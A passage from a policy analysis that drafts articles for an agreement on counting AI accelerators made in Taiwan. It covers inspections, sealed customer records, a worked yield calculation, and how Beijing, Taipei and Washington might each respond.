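The 1971 agreement began with an inventory carried over from 1964, but no such inventory exists for AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. For some of the rest, only the owner's country or type is known, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The parties should add a one-off declaration of past production, going as far back as TSMC's records allow. This would tell inspectors how many older chips to look for, though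 not where they are.

Chip designs change quickly, so the definition of a "large AI die" belongs in an annex that the parties can revise by letter. Section 31 of the trilateral agreement provides a slower way to make updates, by letting the two governments have the agreement amended when the IAEA changes its safeguards rules.

### On-site checks and the right to refuse inspectors

> Article 7. Inspectors may visit any declared site on 24 hours' notice and may keep sealed counting equipment at the exit of each packaging line.
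>
> Article 8. TECRO may refuse any proposed inspector within seven days, for any reason, including nationality. It must at all times accept at least 20 inspectors from at least six countries.
>
> Article 9. Companies must keep scrapped packages until an inspector has witnessed their destruction.

Article 7 keeps the nuclear arrangement's short-notice visits but restricts what inspectors see. A nuclear inspector can measure fuel without learning much that is valuable to a competitor, but an expert who toured a packaging line could learn TSMC's methods. Scher and colleagues describe a possible model in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles coming out, but not enter the plants. A counter at the end of a packaging line would work similarly. Inspectors would also need to take some packages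 for testing, because it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do.

The counters would keep working between inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring.

A counter can't detect chips made on an undeclared production line. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random visits to fabrication plants to look for unregistered chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Inspectors could make a similar estimate from the number of packaging machines. If a site had enough of them to package 400,000 accelerators a month but declared half that, inspectors would ask what the other machines were used for.

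The trilateral agreement leaves the rules on inspectors to a separate IAEA document. Under the fallback in the 2013 agreement, TECRO must not "unreasonably" refuse the people AIT sends, and it may have its own staff accompany them. The draft keeps the escorts but drops the reasonableness test. Taipei would almost certainly refuse Chinese citizens, and if the test applied, Beijing would call that unreasonable and the inspectorate might have to settle the argument before every visit. Article 8 instead lets Taipei refuse anyone, as long as enough inspectors remain.

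Beijing could fairly object that it has no reason to trust counts made by teams that exclude its citizens. To partly answer this, Chinese engineers could examine the counting equipment before it is installed, and Beijing could help choose at random which packages inspectors test. Each member that wished to take part would submit a sealed number. They would then open their numbers, and the sum would determine the sample. Nobody could steer the choice, because each member would have fixed its number before seeing the others. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use coin-flip protocols for the same purpose in their design for monitoring data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

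The draft can divide costs as section 27 of the nuclear agreement does. Each party pays its own costs, but the inspectorate reimburses special expenses incurred at its written request if it was warned beforehand that it would have to pay. Special expenses should include TSMC's lost production if inspectors ask it to stop a production line.

### Confidentiality and findings

> Article 10. For each item, the company must record the customer and the consignee in sealed form. The inspectorate may open a seal only if no buyer has declared the serial number within 120 days, or if the inspectorate gives TECRO written grounds for suspicion.
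>
> Article 11. Inspectors may read yield records on site but may not copy or remove them.
>
> Article 12. The inspectorate must send its findings to TECRO and AIT when it sends them to its members, and must warn TECRO if it learns that someone has diverted items made in the territory.

The trilateral agreement has no confidentiality clause of its own, and section 10 lets either government obtain both inventories on two weeks' notice. A chip agreement with the same rule would let the US government see the orders of every TSMC customer, including foreign competitors of American companies.

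The seal in Article 10 would be a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the contents and a long random number. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that the commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open it to show different contents. TSMC could then give the inspectorate a sealed customer name for every accelerator without being able to change the name later. The serial numbers should be random, because if they were sequential, a competitor who saw a few could estimate TSMC's output.

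Cankaya and colleagues propose a similar sequence for data centres. Equipment records hashes of all information entering and leaving the centre, and an auditor can later demand the data behind a particular hash. That data goes to a facility that checks it without exposing it more widely. For chips, the facility could be a secure reading room in Taiwan.

A seal shows only that a record has not changed since TSMC filed it. When TSMC made dies for Sophgo that ended up with Huawei, a sealed record would have preserved Sophgo's name, so inspectors would still have known to question Sophgo first.

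Article 11 adapts a rule that Scher and colleagues wrote for AI training runs. Under that rule, inspectors have supervised access to code and data but may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Article 12 goes further than the nuclear agreement, which guarantees Taipei the inventories and notice of any finding of a breach.

### Breach, withdrawal and fallback

> **Article 13.** If a declaration is late, incomplete or wrong, TECRO has 30 days from the inspectorate's notice to correct it. After that, the inspectorate may declare a breach and withhold certificates for the items concerned. An estimate based on wafers is not enough to establish a breach. **Article 14.** Any party may withdraw on twelve months' notice. Companies must keep their records of declared items for six years, even after a withdrawal. **Article 15.** If the inspectorate stops work for 60 days, TECRO must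 continue to file sealed declarations with a neutral custodian. Inspectors from at least three governments, acceptable to both AIT and TECRO, must take over the counters and visits.

Section 23 of the nuclear agreement gives an offender a "reasonable time" to correct a breach, and its penalties mostly assume that the offender is a member of the IAEA. Article 13 of the draft sets a deadline and uses a commercial penalty. The penalty works only if member governments refuse to import accelerators without certificates, which would hurt American buyers as well as TSMC. Governments might refuse one doubtful batch, but probably not a year's output.

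The last sentence of Article 13 reverses the nuclear rule that the IAEA's plutonium figure stands until the parties agree on another. An inspectorate's calculation from wafers would be too uncertain to stand by default, as the worked example below shows.

The draft would keep the nuclear agreement's arbitration panel for disputes. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration would appoint any missing arbitrators, instead of the President of the International Court of Justice, who might not act for Taipei.

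The twelve months' notice of withdrawal comes from the 2013 agreement and replaces the six months in the trilateral one. The longer period would give other governments time to improve their own checks on buyers. After a withdrawal, the nuclear agreement continues to cover plutonium in Taiwan, but most accelerators would already be abroad, so only the duty to keep records can usefully continue. Six years of records should cover the working life of an AI chip, which Scher and colleagues put at a few years.

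Article 15 changes the 2013 fallback, under which American inspectors could take over if the IAEA stopped inspecting. The United States has no obvious reason to hide plutonium in Taiwan, but its companies buy most of the accelerators, so other countries would more readily believe a team that included, say, Dutch and South Korean inspectors. Beijing might still reject such a team. If the inspectorate returned, it could open the custodian's files and know that nobody had rewritten them in its absence.

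### A worked declaration

Suppose TSMC uses 10,000 wafers in a month to make one accelerator design. Each wafer is 300 mm across, and each accelerator needs two logic dies of 800 mm². By area, a wafer has room for 88 dies, but rectangles fit badly against a round edge, so it yields about 64 whole ones. If 70% of the dies are usable and TSMC loses 5% of the packages in assembly, inspectors would calculate:

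- 10,000 wafers × 64 dies = 640,000 dies
- 640,000 × 70% = 448,000 usable dies
- 448,000 ÷ 2 = 224,000 packages begun
- 224,000 × 95% = 212,800 finished accelerators

Buyers declare 200,000 for the matching period. The difference of 12,800 assumes that the usable share is exactly 70%. If that is right, the difference looks like enough hardware for a large secret data centre.

| Usable share of dies | Packages begun | Finished accelerators | Difference from the buyers' 200,000 |
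|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 208,000 | 197,600 | 2,400 fewer |
| 70% | 224,000 | 212,800 | 12,800 more |
| 75% | 240,000 | 228,000 | 28,000 more |

Each percentage point of usable share changes the answer by 3,040 accelerators. The two figures would agree if the usable share were about 65.8%, or if the packaging loss were 10.7% instead of 5%. The gap therefore doesn't prove wrongdoing, and an inspectorate that accused someone because of it could easily be wrong.

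If the counters record 212,800 finished packages, the usable share no longer matters, because inspectors are comparing one count with another. But the difference of 12,800 accelerators is less than two days' output, so packages in transit at the end of the month could account for all of it.

Other records could confirm the package count. Al Ramiah and colleagues would compare a plant's declared output with its production logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase and deployment data from large users. Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory could provide another check because they know how many stacks they delivered. If each accelerator needs eight stacks, 224,000 packages would use 1,792,000.

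Inspectors should also look at the scrap. A 5% loss means 11,200 scrapped packages, almost as many as the missing accelerators, and someone could hide working accelerators by recording them as scrap. Article 9 is meant to prevent this. It follows Scher and colleagues, who would count broken chips as working until inspectors certify that they were destroyed.

Serial numbers would let inspectors identify each of the 12,800 chips. Suppose 9,500 appear in the buyers' next declaration and inspectors find 2,300 in a server maker's warehouse. If nobody has declared the remaining 1,000 after 120 days, the inspectorate can unseal the customer names for those chips and question the consignees. The customer names for the other 211,800 chips stay sealed.

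A serial number on a list does not prove that the accelerator is where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The paper advises inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them, test that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering.

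Inspectors would only have to test a random sample of the declared accelerators. If 12,800 of 212,800 were dummies, testing 49 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1,000 were dummies, inspectors would need to test about 640 for the same chance. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly selected chips, but this would be difficult if the chips are in another country.

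An electronic identity would be harder to fake than a sticker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that could sign cryptographic certificates about the work they have done. An accelerator could identify itself to an inspector in the same way, by signing a reply with a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted such a key could fake the chip's location, and the key would also let them fake its identity.

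Avellar and Grunewald also consider checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies to trusted servers. This method is cheap but provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. TSMC's declarations would be most useful at that stage, because inspectors would learn from them which chips should later come online.

### Signs that the channel is failing

The inspectorate should keep a public record of how well the agreement is working, since problems could build up for months before anyone declares a breach. One late declaration may mean only that TSMC changed its software. Several late declarations in a year, especially for months when output jumped, would suggest that someone is choosing which data to release.

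American review before filing would be more serious. Under Article 5, the inspectorate and AIT receive the totals at the same time. If AIT regularly gets them several days earlier, or TECRO says it is waiting for American comments, Washington has gained a chance to edit the figures. TSMC could help expose any changes by sending the inspectorate a sealed copy of its totals on the day it reports to Taipei.

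Inspectors should expect Taipei to refuse Chinese citizens. It would be more worrying if Taipei refused an inspector who had asked about scrap on the previous visit, or kept the pool of inspectors at the minimum of 20 for months.

Some warning signs would appear in the data itself. The share of packages recorded as scrap might rise without a change in design, counters might fail repeatedly on the same line, or the share of serial numbers that no buyer declares might grow. Inspectors should also check whether TECRO regularly corrects its totals upward just after buyers report higher ones, because Taiwan may then be declaring only what the inspectorate can already learn elsewhere.

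The inspectorate could also be at fault. It might stop making short-notice visits because they cause arguments, or stop sending warnings to Taiwan because a member objects. Taiwan's government would then have less reason to file its declarations on time, and outsiders might notice the late declarations before they noticed the inspectorate's failure.

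## What Beijing, Taipei and Washington would each accept

The draft agreement is between the inspectorate, AIT and TECRO. Beijing would not be a party to it, but as a founding member of the inspectorate it could try to stop the inspectorate from signing. None of the three governments appears to have published a position on an AI inspectorate, so their likely answers have to be inferred from what they have said about Resolution 2758, Taiwan's part in other bodies, and chips.

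On that evidence, all three might tolerate an arrangement in which Taiwan reports its chip totals directly, China reports its own, and Beijing never has to vote on an agreement with Taipei. But Beijing and Washington would first have to want the counts, and their AI talks in late 2026 had not reached that point.

### What Beijing says it would allow

Beijing's position paper of 30 September 2025 on Resolution 2758 rules out an agreement that Taipei signs as a government. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs quotes a UN legal opinion that the authorities in Taipei do not "enjoy any form of government status". The ministry also accuses Washington of casting doubt on Taiwan's status to help it seek "international space". The ministry would presumably say the same of a three-party chip agreement.

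Four months earlier, another Chinese office, the Taiwan Affairs Office, had been more accommodating. In a statement carried in China Daily's *Q&A* (2025), the office, which is the part of China's cabinet that handles relations with the island, ruled out membership for Taiwan in bodies that admit only states. But it defended two past invitations under the name "Chinese Taipei", to the World Health Assembly as an observer and to the 2013 assembly of the UN's civil aviation agency as a guest. The office said Beijing makes "tailored arrangements" for intergovernmental bodies that also admit regions, such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and is "pragmatic and adaptable" about non-governmental bodies, such as the International Olympic Committee.

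The inspectorate's founders could therefore design it to make Taiwan's participation easier. If their treaty admitted only states, Taiwan would be a guest at best. If it also admitted regional authorities, Beijing could apply a policy it already has. The founders could also have a non-governmental technical body collect the chip counts and pass them on. Beijing's stated rules are loosest for such bodies, though governments might trust their figures less.

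The Taiwan Affairs Office makes Taiwan's participation conditional on the "1992 Consensus", the formula that there is one China but each side may interpret what that means. It blames the end of the invitations on the DPP's refusal to accept this formula. President Lai Ching-te belongs to the DPP and his term runs until May 2028, so Beijing is unlikely to approve a visible role for Taiwan before then under any name.

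Beijing has been more relaxed about data than about attendance. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly again declined to discuss inviting Taiwan. China's foreign ministry said in a statement that Taiwan had no right to attend without Beijing's consent, according to *Защо на 79-ата Световна здравна асамблея беше отхвърлено предложението, свързано с Тайван*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that printed the statement. But the ministry also said that Taiwan could promptly receive the WHO's emergency information and supply information in return, and that Beijing had approved 18 visits by Taiwanese experts to WHO activities in the past year.

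The ministry was answering critics, so it had reason to exaggerate how well this works. Even so, Beijing was publicly defending an arrangement in which Taiwan sends data to a UN agency, which it could do because it presents the arrangement as its own act of care for "Taiwan compatriots". For chips, it would probably want to announce that the central government had made suitable arrangements for manufacturers in the Taiwan region. Taipei would hate the announcement, but it would not change the data.

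### Whether the motive of 1983 carries over

When Beijing agreed in 1983 not to oppose nuclear inspections in Taiwan, its officials told the Americans that the inspections served China's own interest. A CIA memorandum records this statement but not the reasoning behind it. The obvious explanation is that Beijing did not want Taiwan to have a nuclear weapon. The inspectors were watching a danger to China, and China did not have to open anything of its own to inspection in return.

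American companies buy most of the accelerators TSMC packages, so chip inspectors in Taiwan would mostly be counting American purchases. This gives Beijing a different reason to want the figures. If Taiwan declared 2 million finished accelerators in a quarter, Beijing could assume that most were going to American companies without seeing a customer's name. Beijing already has a rough idea from outside estimates, but a monthly declaration would be more accurate and arrive sooner.

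The same records could embarrass Beijing. They would help inspectors trace accelerators smuggled into China, and would have shown Sophgo's order for chips that ended up with Huawei. But each year TSMC's records contain less that Beijing would want to hide. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while foreign suppliers' share falls from 34% to 21%. If this continues, inspectors will learn less from TSMC's records about China's computing power and more about America's, so Washington will want the books of SMIC and Huawei opened in exchange.

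Beijing would have to give up more for this information now than in 1983. To get a reliable count of its rival's chip production, it would have to declare its own, and it would do that only if it had accepted some limit on AI and wanted to check that Washington was keeping to it too. A Chinese government that was only trying to catch up would prefer to use outside estimates and keep its own factories closed to inspectors.

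A new agreement would also be politically harder for Beijing to accept. In 1983 it only had to leave an existing agreement alone, whereas a Chinese vote for a new one with TECRO could look like recognition. The CIA's analysts thought Beijing wanted to keep "the right to define the future nature and scope" of the IAEA's presence in Taiwan. China would be in a much better position to insist on such a right as a founder of the inspectorate than it was in 1983, when it was asking to join an existing agency.

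The old motive therefore applies only in part. If Beijing wants to verify an AI agreement with Washington, it has a strong reason to let Taiwan's data reach the inspectorate, but no strong reason to publicly approve of how Taiwan sends it.

### Taipei's reading of Resolution 2758

Taiwan's government denies that Resolution 2758 gives Beijing any say over Taiwan's data. UDN's *外交部：2758號決議未提及台灣 聯合國勿配合中國*, a Taiwanese news report from the resolution's 55th anniversary year, reports the foreign ministry's argument that the resolution does not mention Taiwan or authorise Beijing to represent it, and that only Taiwan's elected government can speak for its 23 million people in international bodies. The ministry also asks the UN to stay neutral.

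The dispute now recurs every year. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion* (2026) reports that Taipei began its latest push for admission on 1 September. A week later, according to Global Times' *Lai authorities' distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026), Beijing's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was asked about a speech in which Lai had called Taiwan a "sovereign independent nation". She replied that Taiwan "will never be a country".

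Taipei has gained some support outside Washington. In 2024 the Dutch House of Representatives and the Australian Senate passed resolutions stating that Resolution 2758 does not involve Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times. The German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*, a critique by an American think tank, blames UN officials as well as Beijing for spreading a flawed reading. The European Union is more cautious. Its diplomatic service said in May 2026 that Taiwan should take part "wherever this is consistent with the rules or practice of the organization" (Taipei Times, *US, EU voice support for Taiwan after no WHA invite*, 2026). If the EU applied this to an inspectorate, its support would depend on whether the founding treaty left room for Taiwan to take part.

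Taipei objects to names such as "Taiwan, China". In March 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the UN could refer to the island only as "Taiwan, Province of China". Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with Beijing, rejected this, according to the Taipei Times.

Taipei has admitted IAEA inspectors for decades while the agency printed "Taiwan, China" in its reports, so it seems to care more about what it signs than about what others print. It probably could not accept "Taiwan, China" in the agreement itself, but it might tolerate an awkward heading in the inspectorate's annual report. "Chinese Taipei" would be the best heading, because Taiwan already uses it in APEC and Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office lists it among the names in use. Beijing would probably first ask for "Taiwan, China" and cite the IAEA as precedent.

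### What Taiwan's parties would have to agree on

Lai's government could not deliver the data alone. Taiwan's legislature would have to pass the reporting statute, and the two main opposition parties, the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP), together hold a majority there.

The KMT and the TPP both reject Beijing's use of Resolution 2758. Lo Chih-chiang, a deputy secretary-general of the KMT's caucus, said in March 2025 that his party had always opposed the resolution. The KMT has its own grievance because it governed the Republic of China when the resolution expelled that government's representatives. The TPP wanted the legislature to declare that the resolution does not involve Taiwan. But the parties failed to agree on such a declaration in October 2024, according to the Taipei Times.

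If the KMT and DPP couldn't agree on a declaration with no practical effect, they would find it harder still to agree on a statute that opened TSMC's records to foreigners. The KMT's complaint in 2021 that Taipei was giving in to an American data request suggests how it might attack such a bill. The KMT might be easier to persuade on what name Taiwan uses, since it accepts the 1992 Consensus and used "Chinese Taipei" at the World Health Assembly when it governed. Objections to that name would come from DPP supporters. Neither party appears to have taken a position on giving chip data to an AI inspectorate, so these are guesses from their past behaviour.

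Taipei would mainly gain international standing. Its officials would file declarations with an international security body, answer the body's questions and receive its warnings, without any UN reform. Other governments could see in practice that Beijing cannot supply these records. The DPP would have a result to show for years of campaigning, and the KMT could support a technical arrangement without endorsing formal independence.

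The larger risk is that trade secrets could leak, especially with Chinese staff in the inspectorate. The draft agreement's limits on inspectors and customer records would reduce that risk, but Taipei would still have to trust an organisation in which Beijing had influence.

The effect on Taipei's bargaining power is harder to assess. Many people in Taiwan believe that other countries' need for its chips helps protect the island. In March 2025 TSMC announced a further $100 billion of American investment, after President Trump threatened tariffs on chips. Taiwan's Presidential Office promised that the most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported. A monthly count would let Washington see how soon it could manage without Taiwan's packaging lines. But Washington can already learn much of this from TSMC's American customers, and an inspectorate that depended on Taiwan's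 declarations would give other governments one more reason to care what happened there. Taipei would probably lose little bargaining power by sharing the data, unless it let somebody else take over the filing.

### Washington's statements and Trump's diplomacy

American officials have challenged Beijing's reading of Resolution 2758 more openly since 2025. In March of that year the State Department said the resolution "puts no limits on any country's sovereign choice to engage substantively with ...", according to the Taipei Times. In April an American diplomat criticised Beijing's position at the UN Security Council. Taiwan's foreign ministry said this was the first time the United States had raised the issue in a council meeting, the newspaper reported.

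A 2025 congressional resolution takes the same position. It distinguishes Resolution 2758 from the one-China principle and states that countries that voted for the first did not necessarily accept the second. According to Taiwan's Central News Agency, a senior State Department official told Latin American countries in July 2026 that Washington does not accept the principle and urged them to work more closely with Taiwan.

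These statements would give American negotiators enough legal cover to sign through AIT, but they don't show how much President Trump would concede to include Taiwan. According to Fox News (2026), the Chinese account of his Beijing summit with Xi Jinping in May 2026 made Taiwan a central issue, while the White House account left it out. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

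Trump's reported words fit long-standing American policy. Beijing would prefer Washington to say that it "opposes" independence, a distinction that Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) discussed after the meeting. Hours earlier, Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks, but it was important enough for Xi to raise and for Beijing to publicise.

Washington has also grown less willing to work through international bodies. It left the WHO in January 2026, though a State Department spokesperson still called for Taiwan's inclusion in such organisations that May. American support for a seat for Taiwan counts for less in a body the United States has left, and an AI inspectorate would need Washington to join and stay.

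### Why Washington might control the data, or trade it away

Monthly totals from Taiwan would let Beijing track America's build-up of computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American AI labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government with this view would want to see the figures first and decide how much Beijing learned. It would also want the customers' names, because it is trying to stop chips from reaching China.

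But the totals could also be an easy concession for Washington. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". Bessent said the same day that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier accelerator, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. If Beijing wanted something in return for accepting limits on AI, a president could offer it figures about chips more easily than the chips themselves. He could also offer to reduce Taiwan's role, which would cost American companies nothing.

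Beijing would probably welcome that second offer. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), an analysis of the May summit by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls and to encourage American pressure to "manage" Taiwan. Washington has plenty of ways to apply that pressure. Taiwan depends on American arms, and its 2026 trade deal shows how readily it adjusts its chip policy in return for lower tariffs.

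If Taipei filed its own data and sent a copy to the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington would lose control of the figures but could trust them more. Washington could also answer any accusation from Beijing that it had edited them. An American government that meant to keep an AI agreement should prefer this arrangement, but one that wanted room to cheat or renegotiate later would want to handle the data itself.

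### What the US–China AI talks have covered

After their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi announced regular talks on AI, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents.

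Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computer systems, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The channel would not need chip counts to handle either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

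Chips barely came up at the September summit. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the US had taken national security export controls "off the table". The Korea Times noted that China's list of eight results from the summit did not mention export controls.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command of them, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

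In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and keeping AI under human control. Xinhua doesn't connect his remarks on AI with those on Taiwan, and it doesn't mention chips. The chip disputes were still unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Back in Washington, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when the two sides would negotiate them.

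The guardrails could eventually lead to an inspectorate. Taiwan's records would become important if the guardrails limit the size of training runs, because inspectors would then need to know where the chips are. Counting accelerators would be of little help if the guardrails only require humans to approve military action. Neither government had published anything by late November showing that they had discussed a limit on training runs, or Taiwan's part in checking one.

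### Terms all three might tolerate

The table gives each government's likely reaction to the six possible routes for the data. All the entries are judgements from the evidence above.

| Route | Beijing | Taipei | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party agreement | Would reject it in a vote, but might let it pass as a technical arrangement | Would accept if it files its own data | Would accept if China also reports |
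| Copies from Washington | Would reject American figures about American purchases | Would dislike it but could live with it | Would like the control |
| Contract with TSMC | The easiest for it to accept | Might accept it as a start, though it gains no standing | Would accept if customers' names stay sealed |
| Taiwanese pledge | Would denounce any claim to statehood and might use the data anyway | Would accept | Would accept, but might want something firmer |
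| Special membership | Would probably reject it while the DPP governs | Would like it best | Would support it in public, but might trade it away |
| Reporting through Beijing | Would like it best | Would reject | Would probably reject |

The three-party agreement looks possible if Beijing doesn't have to vote on it. The founders could give the inspectorate's director a general power in the treaty, which Beijing could support without mentioning Taiwan. No government has proposed such a clause, but it might read:

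> The director may make technical arrangements with any company or authority that holds production records. Such an arrangement implies no opinion on anyone's legal status.

The director could then use this power to sign with AIT and TECRO, and Beijing could state its objection for the record, as it did when it joined the IAEA. Beijing would understand what the clause was for. The wording would only spare it from approving an agreement with Taipei by name, and Beijing would accept that only if it wanted the data.

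Beijing might demand that members approve each arrangement separately. That would give it a veto over Taiwan's participation, and the others should refuse. They could instead offer to let members review arrangements every five years and end one by majority vote. Beijing could then object at each review but could not stop the inspections alone.

The agreement could keep the draft's wording for Taiwan, and the inspectorate's reports could use "Chinese Taipei". Taipei should ask for a written promise that the name in the reports won't affect who files the data or who receives warnings.

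China and the United States would have to report the accelerators made on their own soil, in the same categories and on the same day as Taiwan. All three could file sealed totals and open them together, so that none could adjust its figure after seeing another's. Members would see only the totals.

Even a total without company names would show Beijing roughly how fast American companies were buying chips. Sealing the names would protect Nvidia from AMD much better than it would protect the United States from China. Washington would have to accept this disclosure in exchange for learning what China makes, and a president unwilling to accept it should not sign a verification agreement.

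Beijing's side of the exchange, letting foreign inspectors count the output of Huawei's suppliers, may be the hardest term to agree on. It has no comparable precedent, whereas disputes about Taiwan's name have several tested solutions. If Beijing refuses, Washington has little reason to let Taiwan share its figures, and it hardly matters who signs for Taiwan.

### What a blockade would do

A technical arrangement can survive political crises short of war. The IAEA's inspections in Taiwan continued through the missile crisis of 1995–96 and China's large military exercises of August 2022. Beijing had little to gain from stopping them, and it might also have little to gain from stopping chip counts that it was using to watch the United States.

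Beijing might begin with a measure short of a full blockade, such as requiring ships and aircraft to clear Chinese customs before they leave Taiwan. It could then offer its customs records to the inspectorate as China's declaration for the island. If the inspectorate accepted them, it would be treating those controls as lawful government. The founders should therefore agree in advance that only the authorities who can admit inspectors to a plant may declare its output. Under that rule, Taipei would remain responsible for the declaration as long as it controlled the factories.

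In a full blockade, Taiwan could probably keep sending data after it could no longer ship chips. A month's declaration of 212,800 accelerators, at 100 bytes each, would be about 21 megabytes, which Taiwan could send by satellite if it lost its undersea cables. Inspectors already on the island could keep visiting the packaging lines, but their replacements might not be able to get there.

A blockade would leave many finished accelerators stuck in Taiwan. In Epoch AI's model, chips ship eight weeks after packaging, so at 212,800 a month, roughly 390,000 would be between those two steps. Some would already be abroad for assembly into servers. The inspectorate would need to know where the rest were, because they would no longer reach the buyers whose reports it uses as a check. Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel, so the plants would have to cut production if the blockade lasted. Inspectors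 should then expect the totals to fall sharply and not treat this as a sign of cheating.

Taipei might also stop cooperating. If Chinese ships were surrounding the island, a declaration that showed Beijing how many accelerators were in Taiwanese warehouses would be hard to defend in the legislature. The agreement should let the inspectorate withhold current figures from any member that is blocking Taiwan's trade, while Taipei continues to file them in sealed form.

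### What an attack would do

A Chinese attack on Taiwan would probably end the data channel. Inspectors would leave, TSMC would stop its production lines, and neither Washington nor Taipei would keep sending figures that Beijing could see.

The records would still need protection, because TSMC would hold the customers' names and the random numbers that open the seals, and an invading army could seize them. TSMC should keep a copy outside Taiwan, with the neutral custodian in the draft agreement, and be able to destroy the records in Taiwan. Without the copy abroad, destroying those records would prevent the inspectorate from ever opening the seals.

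If TSMC's plants stopped, the last complete declarations could remain useful for several years. The world would rely mostly on the accelerators it already had, and the declarations would be the best evidence of how many existed. China's own factories might keep producing, and Washington would badly want a count of their output when Beijing was least likely to allow one.

If Beijing gained control of the plants, the rule about who declares their output would favour it, because only Beijing could then admit inspectors. Governments that refused to recognise the conquest might insist on leaving the entry blank. The founders could write an exception for territory taken by force, but Beijing would never accept a clause so plainly aimed at it. The inspectorate would probably have to accept the occupier's figures or go without any.

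### What a US–China bargain would do

It is easier to imagine Washington and Beijing striking a bargain without Taiwan. According to The Straits Times, Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and expected to meet again in December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. With an AI agreement close, Beijing might ask Washington to drop AIT's signature or to let China's declaration cover Taiwan.

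Taipei has reason to worry about this. The CIA's memorandum on the 1983 understanding mentions no consultation with Taiwan, and Beijing and the WHO settled their 2005 memorandum without Taipei. American law would offer limited protection, because the Taiwan Relations Act does not require a president to have AIT make this agreement or to keep it in force.

Trump might help secure a bargain by repeating that he does not support Taiwanese independence. This would do Taipei little harm, and Beijing could use the statement to explain at home why it was tolerating the inspections. Saying that he "opposes" independence would be a much larger concession. Taipei would see it as a warning that Washington was willing to trade away Taiwan's interests, and legislators who already distrusted the inspectorate would have a good reason to vote against the statute.

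Washington could give up the signature more easily than the data. If it agreed that China would report for Taiwan, Taipei could withhold the figures, and the United States would have to choose between threatening its own chip supply and accepting a Chinese estimate. American negotiators therefore have a practical reason to keep Taipei informed, and to get its consent to the name and the handling of the data before offering either to Beijing.
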